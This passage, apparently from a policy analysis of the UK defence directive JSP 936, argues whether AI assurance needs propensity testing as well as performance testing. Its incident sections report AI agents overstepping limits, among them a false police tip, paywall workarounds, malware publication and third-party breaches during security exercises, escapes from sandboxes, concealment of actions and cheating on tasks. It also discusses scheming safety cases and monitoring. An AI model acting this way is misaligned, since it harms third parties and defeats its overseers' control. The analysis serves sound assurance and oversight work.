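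A defender would answer that this was a bad performance test because the team should have included reports without sources. That is a good answer for known situations, where the two kinds of test overlap. The remaining disagreement is over whether the team must also look for tendencies that its targets do not yet cover.

The Ministry of Defence's cover note poses a further difficulty because it makes compliance depend on how a system does something. A model could meet its accuracy target in an unacceptable way, such as by using another person's login details. However, the Ministry makes this point to explain why it publishes no list of approved systems, and "how" covers choices that people make throughout a system's life. The note is a reason to reject a version of the performance reading that counts only final answers, but it is too general to require a particular kind of test.

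### When the comparison is with a person

Comparing AI with the person it replaces works only if the team knows how both go wrong and can measure the harm from their errors on one scale. Suppose staff officers leave out an important fact in 30 of every 1,000 summaries, while the model does so in 15 and invents an enemy position in two. The model makes fewer errors, 17 to 30, but if an invented position does ten times as much harm as an omission, its weighted total is 35 and the officers' is 30. A team that did not know about the inventions, or counted them as ordinary mistakes, would choose the riskier option.

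Errors can also differ in how they cluster. Suppose 50 headquarters receive the same ambiguous order, and each has a human planner with an independent 2 per cent chance of misreading it. On average one planner will misread it, and the others may notice. If all 50 headquarters instead use one model that answers identically everywhere and misreads 2 per cent of such orders, they will all read most orders correctly but all misread about one in 50. The second case is more dangerous, although the average error rate is the same.

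Often there will be no baseline. Paragraph 76 refers to existing performance targets, but a headquarters may never have measured how accurately its officers summarise reports, and would have to test them first. If a model processes 10,000 reports that nobody previously had time to open, it has not replaced anyone, so paragraph 208 provides no comparison.

These problems are compatible with paragraph 208, which permits the argument but does not guarantee its success. A team can compare journey times, fuel use and accidents for route planning, but for open-ended staff work it would first have to find out how the model fails.

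### Adding targets and watching for the rest

The best reply to all these objections is that the directive already has a way to turn newly discovered dangers into performance requirements. Paragraph 141 requires a hazard analysis to identify dangers that the use of AI introduces. Under paragraph 142, teams must pass any new hazards to the system-level safety process, which deals with them through "derived requirements". If the analysis identifies invented sources as a hazard, the team can set a maximum rate for them and test against it, so no separate duty to test propensities is necessary.

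Turning hazards into requirements works well for familiar problems. Any competent hazard analysis of a language model in 2026 should include hallucination, hidden instructions in documents and misuse of software permissions. The method works less well for tendencies nobody has thought of, because a hazard cannot become a requirement until someone identifies it. A team could find more of these tendencies by watching what a model does in varied situations before setting targets, which is close to propensity testing. Someone who holds that measured performance satisfies the directive can accept this as a sensible method of hazard analysis and still deny that the directive requires it.

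The other safeguard is monitoring in use, which paragraph 180 requires. Under paragraph 91, teams must withdraw an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. CSIS suggests naming in the contract who would decide on retraining and which events would prompt that decision, such as declining performance or incident reports from operators.

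Richard and colleagues partly support this reply. They conclude that some evidence about AI agents can be gathered only once the agents are in service, so the decision to use one must remain under review, with conditions for when old test results expire. Their doubts about whether test results predict conduct in service also apply to propensity tests, since a model may act differently in a test than at a headquarters. On either reading, more testing before use would not remove the need for monitoring.

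But monitoring finds frequent errors much sooner than rare ones. If a tool produces 200 summaries a day and makes a dangerous error in one of every 10,000, the first will appear after about 50 days on average. If reviewers check only one summary in 20, they will wait about 1,000 days on average to see one, and they will still have to recognise it.

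## The case that the directive already calls for propensity testing

The propensity reading relies mostly on passages outside the principle of understanding. Paragraph 70, in the part of JSP 936 on bias and harm, requires teams to develop monitoring and mitigation strategies where harms may arise, and these must include "sufficient understanding of the AI behaviour". The argument from this requirement to propensity testing has seven steps. "Text" marks a premise taken from the directive's wording, and "fact" marks a claim about language models.

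1. (Text) Where harms may arise, the team's strategies for monitoring and mitigating them must include sufficient understanding of the AI's behaviour (paragraph 70).
2. (Text) The team must analyse the hazards that AI introduces, the effects of its "reasonable failure modes" and any unique safety risks from its behaviour (paragraphs 141, 82 and 191).
3. (Text) The team must test the AI at the boundaries of its ODD, demonstrate safe behaviour outside it, and test again after updates (paragraphs 170, 171, 172 and 209).
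4. (Text) The team must take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds (paragraph 91).
5. (Fact) Some language models have harmful tendencies that do not show in their task scores.
6. (Fact) For some of these tendencies, only propensity testing will give the team sufficient understanding before the model enters use.
7. (Conclusion) Where a model may have such a tendency, the team cannot comply without propensity testing.

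The conclusion that the directive already calls for propensity testing depends partly on facts about models that the Ministry did not write down, so two people could agree on what the directive says and still disagree about the conclusion. The claim that no other kind of testing would be enough is easy to overlook, and it needs the most defending.

### What the compulsory rules ask for

Paragraph 70 applies widely because it covers possible harms, including physical and psychological harm as well as discrimination. Its weak point is the word "behaviour", which engineers often use for what a system does when judged against its requirements. But paragraph 130 recommends that training analysis consider users' need to understand "system behaviour, performance and limitations", which suggests that behaviour and performance are different things. A monitoring strategy also needs a description of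 what to watch for. A team that knows only its summariser's 97 per cent pass rate on reports can notice if the figure falls, but has no particular reason to check for invented sources.

The rules on hazards and failure modes give the argument only limited support, because they require analysis, which a team can do on paper. Engineers could list "the model invents a source" as a hazard and trace its effects without running the model. But the team's risk rating should combine impact with likelihood, and a team that has never measured how often its model works around a restriction has to guess the likelihood or assume the worst.

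Paragraph 171 is more demanding because the team must demonstrate safe behaviour on inputs outside the ODD. The performance targets in paragraph 76 are for the operating context, so they do not cover a tax question put to a logistics summariser. The team has to find out whether the model refuses the question, answers it or treats it as a report, which is effectively a propensity test. Under paragraph 78, the team must define and demonstrate an appropriate response to any such inputs it can reasonably expect. It could therefore set a pass mark, such as refusing 99 of 100 tax questions, and call this performance testing, but the performance reading would then already include some propensity testing.

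Many dangerous tendencies appear inside the ODD. For example, an agent that lacks permission to open the stores database is doing its ordinary job when it decides what to do next. Paragraph 170 requires testing on "realistic edge cases", and a missing permission is surely one. Paragraph 173 also recommends evidence on how far the tests covered "explicit and inferred requirements". Nearly everyone would infer that a stores tool must not borrow a colleague's login, even though few people would think to write that into its specification.

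Updates raise the same issue. Paragraph 172 requires testing existing and new behaviours to check that an update has not caused unwanted effects such as "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old ability while learning a new one. Suppose a supplier's new version still scores 97 per cent, but now invents a source where the old version wrote that there was none. The team can detect this change only if it recorded what the old version did. If the AI is intended to be modified, paragraph 181 also requires procedures that continue to assure "acceptable behaviour", which is a broader standard than accuracy.

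The withdrawal rule in paragraph 91 mostly supports monitoring, since it takes effect once something has gone wrong. But it implies that someone has set acceptable bounds. The Ministry adds that a system may be outside them "on ethical grounds", so a model could meet every accuracy target and still have to be withdrawn.

### Whether task scores miss harmful tendencies

A task score can miss a harmful tendency because the test may never put the model in a situation where the tendency would show. Establishing whether a particular model has such a tendency requires evidence about that model.

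It is harder to show that propensity testing is necessary. Other users may already have reported the tendency, or the supplier may have tested for it and be willing to share the results. The supplier's results would still come from propensity testing, so the argument holds if it requires only that somebody, not necessarily the Ministry, run the tests. Removing the opportunity is a real alternative to testing, and it fits the duty in paragraph 75 to constrain a system's behaviour. If an agent cannot reach anyone else's login details, the team needs to know much less about whether it would use them.

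Testing may not produce understanding either. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines an argument that a model lacks the abilities it would need to deceive its developers and cause severe harm. It lists as an open problem that a model aware of its situation might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. If so, a team would learn little from a clean result about how the model would behave at a headquarters. This weakens the claim that propensity tests are sufficient, but they could still be necessary.

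### What the guidance of 2025 and 2026 says

UK guidance for the public sector began to cover AI systems' tendencies within a year of the directive's publication. Boban (2025), in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, set out a testing framework for the Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of public-sector software testers. One quality to test is "Side Effects & Reward Hacking", where reward hacking means exploiting the measure of success instead of doing the job. Boban's example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for a clean floor but stays near its charging dock to exploit the scoring.

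For AI agents, Boban recommends running simulations and looking for anomalies in their behaviour. Teams should also test a system beyond its normal limits and check that it hands over to a person when it should. Two of the framework's principles are to test autonomy rather than assume it, including during long periods without supervision, and to look for unintended behaviour. These are all forms of propensity testing, although they go by other names. The depth of testing depends on the risk, so an assistant that corrects typing errors needs far less than one that diagnoses illness.

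International guidance uses the term "propensity evaluations". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from NAAIMES, a network of ten members, including the UK, the United States and the European Union, that works on methods for measuring advanced AI. It describes propensity evaluations as measuring how likely a model or system is to behave in certain ways, and separates them from capability evaluations, which measure performance on set tasks. The guidance does not cover propensity evaluations, tests of agents or red teaming, though the network may cover them later.

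A team that relied on the capability advice alone could even hide a tendency. NAAIMES suggests that an evaluator looking for the upper limit of what a model can do may need to adjust the prompts over several runs to reduce refusals. That is sensible for measuring ability, but readiness to refuse is itself a tendency, and an officer may want to know how often the model refuses under the prompts staff will actually use. NAAIMES also warns that automated grading can steer evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. For example, a machine can fairly easily check whether a summary invents a quotation, but not whether it plays down a complaint.

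The next guidance may come closer to what a Ministry team needs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the network would next pay particular attention to "agentic capabilities". It also described a paper on testing whole AI systems, in which its Singaporean counterpart discusses measures that reflect both the outcome and how the system reached it. Earlier in 2026, AISI had reported a consensus that evaluators should test whole systems, but no settled best practice for doing so.

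Teams could record the results of propensity tests in "system cards". According to Whittaker, the Defence AI Centre's handbook recommends these alongside model cards, as a single source of truth about system-level risks. He doesn't mention any specific propensity test in his summary of the handbook.

### Whether paragraph 25 brings the guidance in

Paragraph 25 requires teams to review guidance, including the latest government and commercial material, and consider applying it. The wording has not changed since November 2024, but the amount of material it covers has grown. A team building an agent in December 2026 must therefore review material such as Boban's framework, and in practice should review the network's guidance too.

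The duty is only one of consideration. Boban describes the framework as neither a checklist nor a rigid standard, and CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a post on a government digital blog, calls it a shared baseline that any department can adapt. The reviewers named in the post come from bodies such as the Home Office, NHS England and the Department for Work and Pensions, but none is from the Ministry of Defence. Paragraph 26 goes a little further than paragraph 25 by recommending that programmes adopt civil standards where possible, but this probably adds little support for using a framework that is not meant to be a rigid standard.

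Under paragraph 87, senior leaders must keep "adequate and proportionate evidence" of decisions about managing AI's ethical risks. If a team building an agent reads the guidance on side effects and reward hacking and decides not to test for either, it is probably making such a decision, so it would need to record its reason. A good reason might be that the agent can only read files, but it would not be enough to say that JSP 936 does not mention propensity.

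The network's decision to leave propensity evaluations for later partly supports the argument and partly weakens it. By July 2026 the network, to which the UK belongs, had publicly distinguished capability tests from propensity tests, so a team can hardly treat a capability score as evidence of both. But the network had still not written guidance on running propensity tests in 2026, so it would be surprising if the Ministry had made them compulsory for every language model in 2024.

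### The strong form and the conditional form

Under the strong form of the propensity reading, teams must run propensity tests on every language model within the directive's scope. Under the conditional form, they must do so only where the level of risk, the model's autonomy or its access to tools could make a tendency dangerous.

Someone defending the strong form can point out that almost any language model might cause some harm, so the condition "where harms may arise" excludes very little. The ethical principles also apply to even the least mature technology. But paragraph 70 calls only for "sufficient" understanding, and paragraph 16 recommends applying the whole directive in proportion to the nature of the application. A team whose tool suggests titles for internal newsletters could reasonably decide that it already understands the tool well enough.

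The conditional form fits the directive's text better. Paragraph 6 requires confidence to match the reliance that people place on a system. Paragraph 35 requires teams to take account of how higher autonomy tends to reduce human decision-making. Paragraph 125 requires an analysis of "AI behaviours across all modes of function and levels of autonomy", so a system that can either suggest an action or carry it out needs analysis in both modes. The directive does not list access to tools as a separate trigger, but such access matters because a model that can run commands can act on a bad tendency directly.

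Two hypothetical tools show the difference. One summarises comments from staff surveys for a personnel branch. The other maintains computers on a military network, where it can install updates, move files and change settings.

| | Survey summariser | Network agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do by itself | Write text | Change files and settings |
| A tendency that would matter | Softening complaints from one group of staff | Using access it was not given in order to finish a task |
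| How people might find out | By comparing summaries with the original comments | From logs, if the agent has left them intact |
| Most relevant rules | 69 and 70 | 70, 82, 125, 170, 171 and 191 |
| A reasonable set of tests | Matched comments that differ only in who wrote them | Trials on a copy of the network with some routes blocked, repeated after each update |

The survey tool isn't automatically exempt under the conditional form. In paragraph 96, the Ministry gives human resources software as an example of AI that needs extra governance because it has direct implications for people. An ordinary accuracy check is probably enough if the comments are about canteen food, but if the branch uses the summaries to decide which units to investigate for bullying, a tendency to soften complaints could leave people at risk, and the team ought to test for it. Testing the survey tool might take a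 few days. The network agent needs much more work, because it can act in far more ways and the team has to build an environment where its misbehaviour would do no harm.

### Silence, and the "should" in paragraph 65

JSP 936 does not name propensity tests, but this is weak evidence against the propensity reading because the directive names very few tests of any kind. Paragraph 172 mentions regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work, but most of the other rules describe what a team must show and let it choose the method. In paragraph 206, the Ministry explains that the range of technologies makes it inappropriate to prescribe how to resolve the differences between assuring AI and assuring traditional software. Because the directive does not name propensity tests, however, teams can gain the necessary understanding in other ways, such as from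 a supplier's tests.

Paragraph 65 is harder to reconcile with the argument. It covers AI that interacts with other systems, especially other AI, and says that teams "should" understand its behaviour in that setting. If the directive only recommends understanding behaviour there, it seems odd for it to require this five paragraphs later.

Paragraphs 65 and 70 can be reconciled, because paragraph 65 applies whenever systems interact, even if no harm is expected, while paragraph 70 applies where harm may arise. The last sentence of paragraph 82 also uses "must", requiring teams to consider the potential for "inter-system emergent effects and cascaded failures". Suppose the logistics summariser feeds a second AI that allocates lorries. An invented fuel shortage in one summary could send a convoy to the wrong depot, even though both systems did well in separate tests. The team must at least consider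 that possibility. But "consider" is weaker than "understand", so the objection still has some force for interactions where nobody can identify a likely harm.

### What counts as a reasonable failure mode

Paragraph 82 requires analysis only of "reasonable" failure modes, and the directive doesn't define the word. It presumably means failures that a competent team would expect or take seriously. If so, which failures count as reasonable changes as people learn more about the technology.

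A hazard analysis of a network agent would now look incomplete if it covered neither evasion of controls nor deletion of data. When the Ministry published the directive in November 2024, a team might have dismissed an agent that evades its controls as speculation. But in August 2026 Barrett and colleagues cited an incident involving an OpenAI agent and the AI company Hugging Face, in which they say the agent showed stealth and awareness of its situation. They also cited reports of OpenAI models deleting the contents of hard disks.

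The incidents involved models that could act on computers, so they do little to make disk deletion a reasonable failure mode for a summariser that can only write text. Barrett and colleagues think the Hugging Face incident looks more like a security engineering problem than a new kind of problem, which would favour tighter controls at least as much as more tests. Paragraph 82 calls for teams to set out the effects of a failure and to mitigate it through design where possible, so a team could assume that its agent will try to get around restrictions and design the network accordingly. The incidents have probably added to the failures that a team must analyse, but they do not settle how it must analyse them.

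### Who decides what is sufficient

The word "sufficient" leaves room for judgement, and paragraph 6 gives much of that judgement to risk owners, who must decide whether the evidence is adequate. A risk owner could conclude that an accuracy score and a good supervisor are enough. Cockburn and Farrow list the adequacy of evidence and argument among eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

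Paragraph 166 limits a risk owner's discretion when a team reuses an existing model, which on a natural reading includes adapting a commercial language model to a new task. The risk owner must first be satisfied that they have enough information to understand the risk, and this should include "known errors and weaknesses". Any tendency that the supplier or other users have documented is a known weakness, so the paragraph creates a duty to ask about documented tendencies, but not necessarily to look for undiscovered ones.

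The risk owner's discretion is a good answer to the strong form, because a risk owner can reasonably decide that some tools need no propensity tests. It is a weaker answer to the conditional form, because if an agent's safety depends on what it does when it meets a restriction, and nobody has any evidence about that, the risk owner has no basis for a decision.

### A test of "sufficient understanding"

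Barrett and colleagues propose a more precise way to decide whether understanding is sufficient. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, also worked on the argument templates that Dstl commissioned from Adelard. The group worries that people now produce safety documents under time pressure, sometimes with AI, so a polished document no longer proves that anyone understands the system.

They take their definition of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Roughly, a person understands a subject when they are committed to a connected body of information about it that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence, and lets them draw non-trivial inferences, argue and perhaps act. A list of test scores could be part of that information, but a reader who could not say what would follow from a change in the system or its use would not understand the system.

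The person responsible for a decision to deploy AI must understand the system in its setting, the argument that it is safe, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be making in the first place. For each, they should be able to reason from the evidence to the claims, explain the case in their own words, predict how it would change if circumstances did, challenge it, and say how to revise it. They do not have to master every detail personally. They may rely on an expert's understanding if they can state good grounds for doing so.

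The most useful part for paragraph 70 is a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry records how well the person understands the item (not at all, only its role, partially or fully) and whether the decision depends on understanding it. A gap is harmless if the decision does not depend on it. Otherwise, the person must close the gap, rely on somebody else with stated grounds, or decline to decide. The overall verdict is then "sufficient", "sufficient subject to reservations" or "insufficient".

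For the survey summariser, the first entry in the register might be how the model chooses its words. The head of the personnel branch does not understand this at all, but the decision does not depend on it. This is consistent with paragraph 60, which accepts that individual decisions may be impossible to explain. But if the branch will use the summaries to choose units for investigation, the decision does depend on whether the model softens complaints, so the head of the branch needs a test result or a reliable account from someone who has one.

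For the network agent, one entry would be what it does when its permissions run out. A risk owner who has only an accuracy score for completed updates would understand that behaviour "not at all", and the decision to give the agent access clearly depends on it. Without further evidence, the risk owner would not understand the agent well enough to meet paragraph 70.

Testing is one way to fix this, but the paper's trial shows there are others. Its main example is RobotCorp, an imaginary maker of industrial robots that wants to use a version of Google's Gemini model to write code. The team began with a real safety argument from Google DeepMind that the model lacked the abilities to cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). The argument relied on Google's internal oversight, which a customer does not get when it buys the model. Reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean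 more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep its losses below $10 million.

Barrett and colleagues could not make a convincing case for using the agent as first planned, so they narrowed its use to product development, added controls, and replaced the decision to deploy it with a decision to invest in more controls and evidence. Under their draft safety case, a new version of the model may not add code until the company has revalidated it, which is one way to satisfy paragraphs 172 and 181.

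A Ministry team could do the same with its network agent. If the agent could only propose changes to settings, the decision would depend much less on what it does when it meets a restriction. So even on this demanding account of understanding, paragraph 70 does not always lead to propensity testing. It does so when the agent has to keep the access that makes a tendency dangerous. This states the conditional form more precisely. Controls can also raise new questions about tendencies. If safety depends on a program that monitors the agent's logs, the risk owner needs to know whether the agent ever alters those logs.

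The method is not an official interpretation of JSP 936, and it does not establish what the Ministry meant by "sufficient" in 2024. It is also provisional. Barrett and colleagues designed but did not run tests of a decision-maker's understanding, and after 12 weeks they still lacked the evidence to judge whether RobotCorp's new controls would work. Few teams buying a survey tool could put in that much effort, but they could fill in a short register in an afternoon.

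## What performance tests and propensity tests can show

A risk owner who relies on a test result is using it to predict what a model will do in service. The choice between the two readings of JSP 936 therefore depends partly on whether good task scores predict conduct well enough or propensity tests add something. Incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 provide some evidence, although many happened during the companies' own tests.

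### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic, submitted an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It had also told the model never to log in, enter personal data or "submit anything destructive", according to an AFP report quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). The police's notification email went to spam. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

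The model found a form, filled it in and sent it, so a score based on completed tasks would have counted this as a success, even though the model should not have chosen that task.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of misconduct by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

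Getting around a paywall can produce a correct answer, so a test that marked only answers might have given the model a higher score because of its misconduct. A team could have written a rule against getting around paywalls into the task, but would have been less likely to think of adding "do not send false tips to the police" to a test of web browsing.

### Breaches during security tests

In September, Anthropic had published an assessment of four more serious incidents. All began with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in the public repository from which programmers install most Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials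 leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.

Such an exercise usually measures only whether the model retrieved the data. A model that fails scores zero whether it gives up or spends hours attacking third parties.

Anthropic found these incidents by going back through its transcripts. It first searched roughly 141,000 but missed a set that also had internet access, where it later found the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which needed a second check, and found no other cases as serious.

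AISI had a similar experience with Mythos 5, but it had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 per cent, and allowing for chance, the underlying rate in that set-up was probably between 11 and 35 per cent. AISI was measuring what the model could do, but its runs also gave some evidence of what the model tended to do, because people examined its actions as well as whether it succeeded. A Ministry team could get some propensity evidence with little extra work by keeping full records of its performance tests and reading them.

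OpenAI's disclosures are broadly similar. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), the company reported in August that some of its agents had escaped restricted test environments, worked together and tampered with its systems. Some had tried to hide what they did, and others had cheated on tasks unrelated to security. The misconduct culminated in the breach of Hugging Face in July.

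Outsiders found some of the remaining cases. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI's agents had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, and the company chose not to disclose this because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Fortune (2026) reports that researchers also traced more than 100 messages in which agents used public text-sharing sites to coordinate work on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

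ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic attributed much of the trouble to operational mistakes and to difficult or even impossible problems that led agents to cheat. Task scores are a poor guide to such conduct partly because people who write performance tests choose questions that have answers, so the tests rarely show what a model does when it has no permitted way to succeed.

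The incidents show that task scores can miss dangerous conduct, but they don't show how often this would happen at a headquarters. The models in the security exercises ran without their usual safeguards and had instructions to attack something. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use.

### Whether propensity tests gave any warning

Anthropic already tested its models' conduct before releasing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), published with Haiku 4.5, covers the model's safety when working autonomously and its tendency to take shortcuts in tests. Nine months later, the same model sent the false tip. Anthropic is franker about Mythos 5, writing that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

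The audits failed for much the same reason as task scores do. A propensity test can reveal a tendency only in situations similar to those the tester has thought of, and Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the network was real and had no solution within the permitted area.

The tests did give some warning. Earlier audits had recorded milder versions of the same conduct, such as a model searching for users' credentials, so Anthropic knew about the type of failure but underestimated how bad it could get. There was also weak evidence about Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic had trained two versions, one of which practised on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without those exercises did slightly worse on tests of conduct, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs and too small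 to act on. Anthropic released that version, which employees found much more usable, and now considers leaving the exercises out to have been a mistake.

Anthropic built simulations of the incidents and ran eight models through each. In one, the models could capture the flag only by going outside the permitted area, and the testers counted runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In another, the models worked on ordinary software tasks that they could not complete without testing or breaking through the limits of their "sandbox", a closed-off test environment.

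| Claude model | Severely harmful act in the flag exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5, which caused the worst incident, has by far the highest rate in the flag exercise. However, Anthropic designed the exercise after the incident to reproduce it, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears. A third simulation, based on the Hugging Face breach, is better evidence that such tests measure something real. None of the eight models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs. The test could therefore distinguish a model trained to exploit flaws from models without that training.

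The table also suggests that a single propensity score could mislead. The eight models' rankings on the two exercises have a rank correlation of exactly zero, so a model's place in one does not help predict its place in the other. Mythos 5.1, for example, never tried to leave the sandbox but committed a severely harmful act in a third of the flag exercises. Eight models are too few to conclude that the two tendencies are unrelated, and Anthropic warns against using the results for fine comparisons, partly because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But if two tests of recklessness by the same company can give such different results, a Ministry team should be wary of relying on a supplier's general score for conduct and would do better to test situations close to its own use.

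Training can also make a propensity score a worse guide to how a model behaves outside the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which the model might misbehave. When they trained a model directly on similar cases, its test score improved but its results on separate audits did not. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a task much less like the test, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories of AI behaving well, also helped.

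An excellent score on a published propensity test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations if the supplier trained it on similar cases, whether or not the supplier meant to improve the score. A Ministry team could ask the supplier about this, and should also keep some test cases of its own that no supplier has seen. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

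### What a game can show

Headquarters staff are more likely to care whether a model recommends too much force. Drinkall's simulated crises, described earlier, are in effect a propensity test for this. An accuracy test on map reading or logistics would not have shown how much the models differed in their readiness to strike civilian targets.

The number of strikes that Drinkall counted can't be used as a forecast, because a game differs from a deployment. Nobody dies in a simulated strike, the rules limit what each side can do, and a model trained on a lot of fiction about crises may produce a dramatic one. In a real headquarters, staff officers would also question a proposed strike, and a commander could refuse it. The comparison between the models is more useful because both played under the same conditions. However, the zero correlation between Anthropic's two exercises is a reason to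 repeat even a comparison in a setting closer to the intended use.

People raise the same objection to other constructed scenarios. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on one in which Claude defied a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive and helped an employee raise the alarm about a safety problem. The Bureau noted that the researchers had deliberately constructed the scenario, which raises questions about what such findings can prove. The lead researcher replied that the findings still expose serious gaps in control and accountability. Anthropic defends its own case studies on the more practical ground that once someone can point to an agent altering records or hiding a change to its code, other people can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

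It seems right to use a game to decide what to test. If a planning model recommends striking a power station in a simulated crisis, the team should test how the model treats power stations, and perhaps have the software flag every such recommendation. The result doesn't show how often the model would recommend such a strike in a real operation.

### From the test to the headquarters

Both kinds of test are subject to a general problem that Richard and colleagues describe in their study of military command and control. They find that the weak part of an assurance case for AI agents is the argument that connects the evidence with the claims. A team may have a precise claim and carefully collected results but still lack a good reason to expect the same results in the field.

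The argument usually depends on the eight assumptions mentioned earlier, which the study sorts into four groups. Testers assume they can specify what the system may do, what inputs it will receive and what it will connect to. They assume the system stays the same, in that its behaviour is repeatable, old evidence remains valid and its objectives don't shift. They also assume that parts that work separately will work together, and that people can supervise the result.

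Memory can undermine the assumption that the system stays the same. An agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks changes slightly each week, even if nobody updates it. Suppose a human planner regularly rejects cautious options and the agent remembers this. By the third month, the agent may have stopped offering them, even though it offered many when the team tested it with an empty memory.

Long tasks cause another difficulty, because each output becomes the next input. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, it will get all 20 steps of a task right only 82 per cent of the time. But the errors may not be independent, since one wrong figure can make every later step wrong, or a later check can catch it. Testing the steps separately therefore does not reliably predict whether the agent will get the whole task right.

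These problems affect propensity tests as much as performance tests. They affect simple tools less, and Richard and colleagues exclude models that answer a single request and remember nothing afterwards. A tool that summarises one report at a time is therefore easier to test for either performance or propensity.

### A safety case with a missing link

Google DeepMind's published case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what can go wrong in the argument even when the testing is thoughtful. The company argues that, to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most capable humans and awareness of its own situation. It then uses tests to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

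*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praise the case's clarity but reject its claim that severe harm requires such stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software installation mistake at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both incidents required only access to an important system and a failure of the ordinary checks, not concealment.

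If the reviewers are right, the conclusion would not follow even if Gemini failed every test of stealth. A Ministry team would make the same mistake if it showed that its model never invents a source and concluded that the model's summaries are safe, because a summary with perfect references can still omit important information, such as the presence of a minefield.

The reviewers also could not tell what system the case covered. "The AI model" might mean the language model alone or the model with its tools and memory, and "internal deployment" might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They had limited contact with Google DeepMind, so the company may have unpublished answers. Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the test evidence formally by asking how strongly each result supported the claim that relied on it. They valued having to examine the evidence from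 different angles, but did not find the outputs directly useful. Judging such an argument still seems to depend more on looking for gaps than on calculation.

Google DeepMind was also arguing from what its model could not do. A team that relies on propensity tests has to argue from what a capable model tends not to do, which is harder, and one convincing counter-example could refute the argument.

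### A planning assistant

Suppose a headquarters wants a language model to draft courses of action. A planner gives it an order, a list of units and the latest intelligence, and it returns three options for moving the force. It can look up fuel and ammunition stocks in a database but cannot issue orders. The two readings of JSP 936 would lead to different tests of this model.

| Situation | Tests on the performance reading | What the propensity reading adds |
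|---|---|---|
| An ordinary order | Share of drafts that respect every limit in the order, against a target | Little |
| An order that no plan can satisfy | Only if the team has set a target for it | How often the model drops a limit without telling the planner |
| Intelligence with gaps | Whether the draft repeats the available facts correctly | How often the model invents an enemy position to fill a gap |
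| Several lawful options | Whether each option is workable | How often the model puts the most forceful one first, with and without a tight deadline |
| No access to the stores database | Whether the stock figures are right | Whether the model reports the problem or looks for another way in |
| A new version of the model | The same tests against the same targets | The same trials, compared with the old version's results |

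A good hazard analysis could turn anything in the table's right-hand column into a performance target, so the difference between the columns may be smaller in practice than it appears.

Suppose the team runs 300 orders from past exercises through the model, once each, and experienced planners check the drafts and find no failures. A draft fails if it breaks a limit in the order, such as a boundary the force must not cross, without a warning to the planner.

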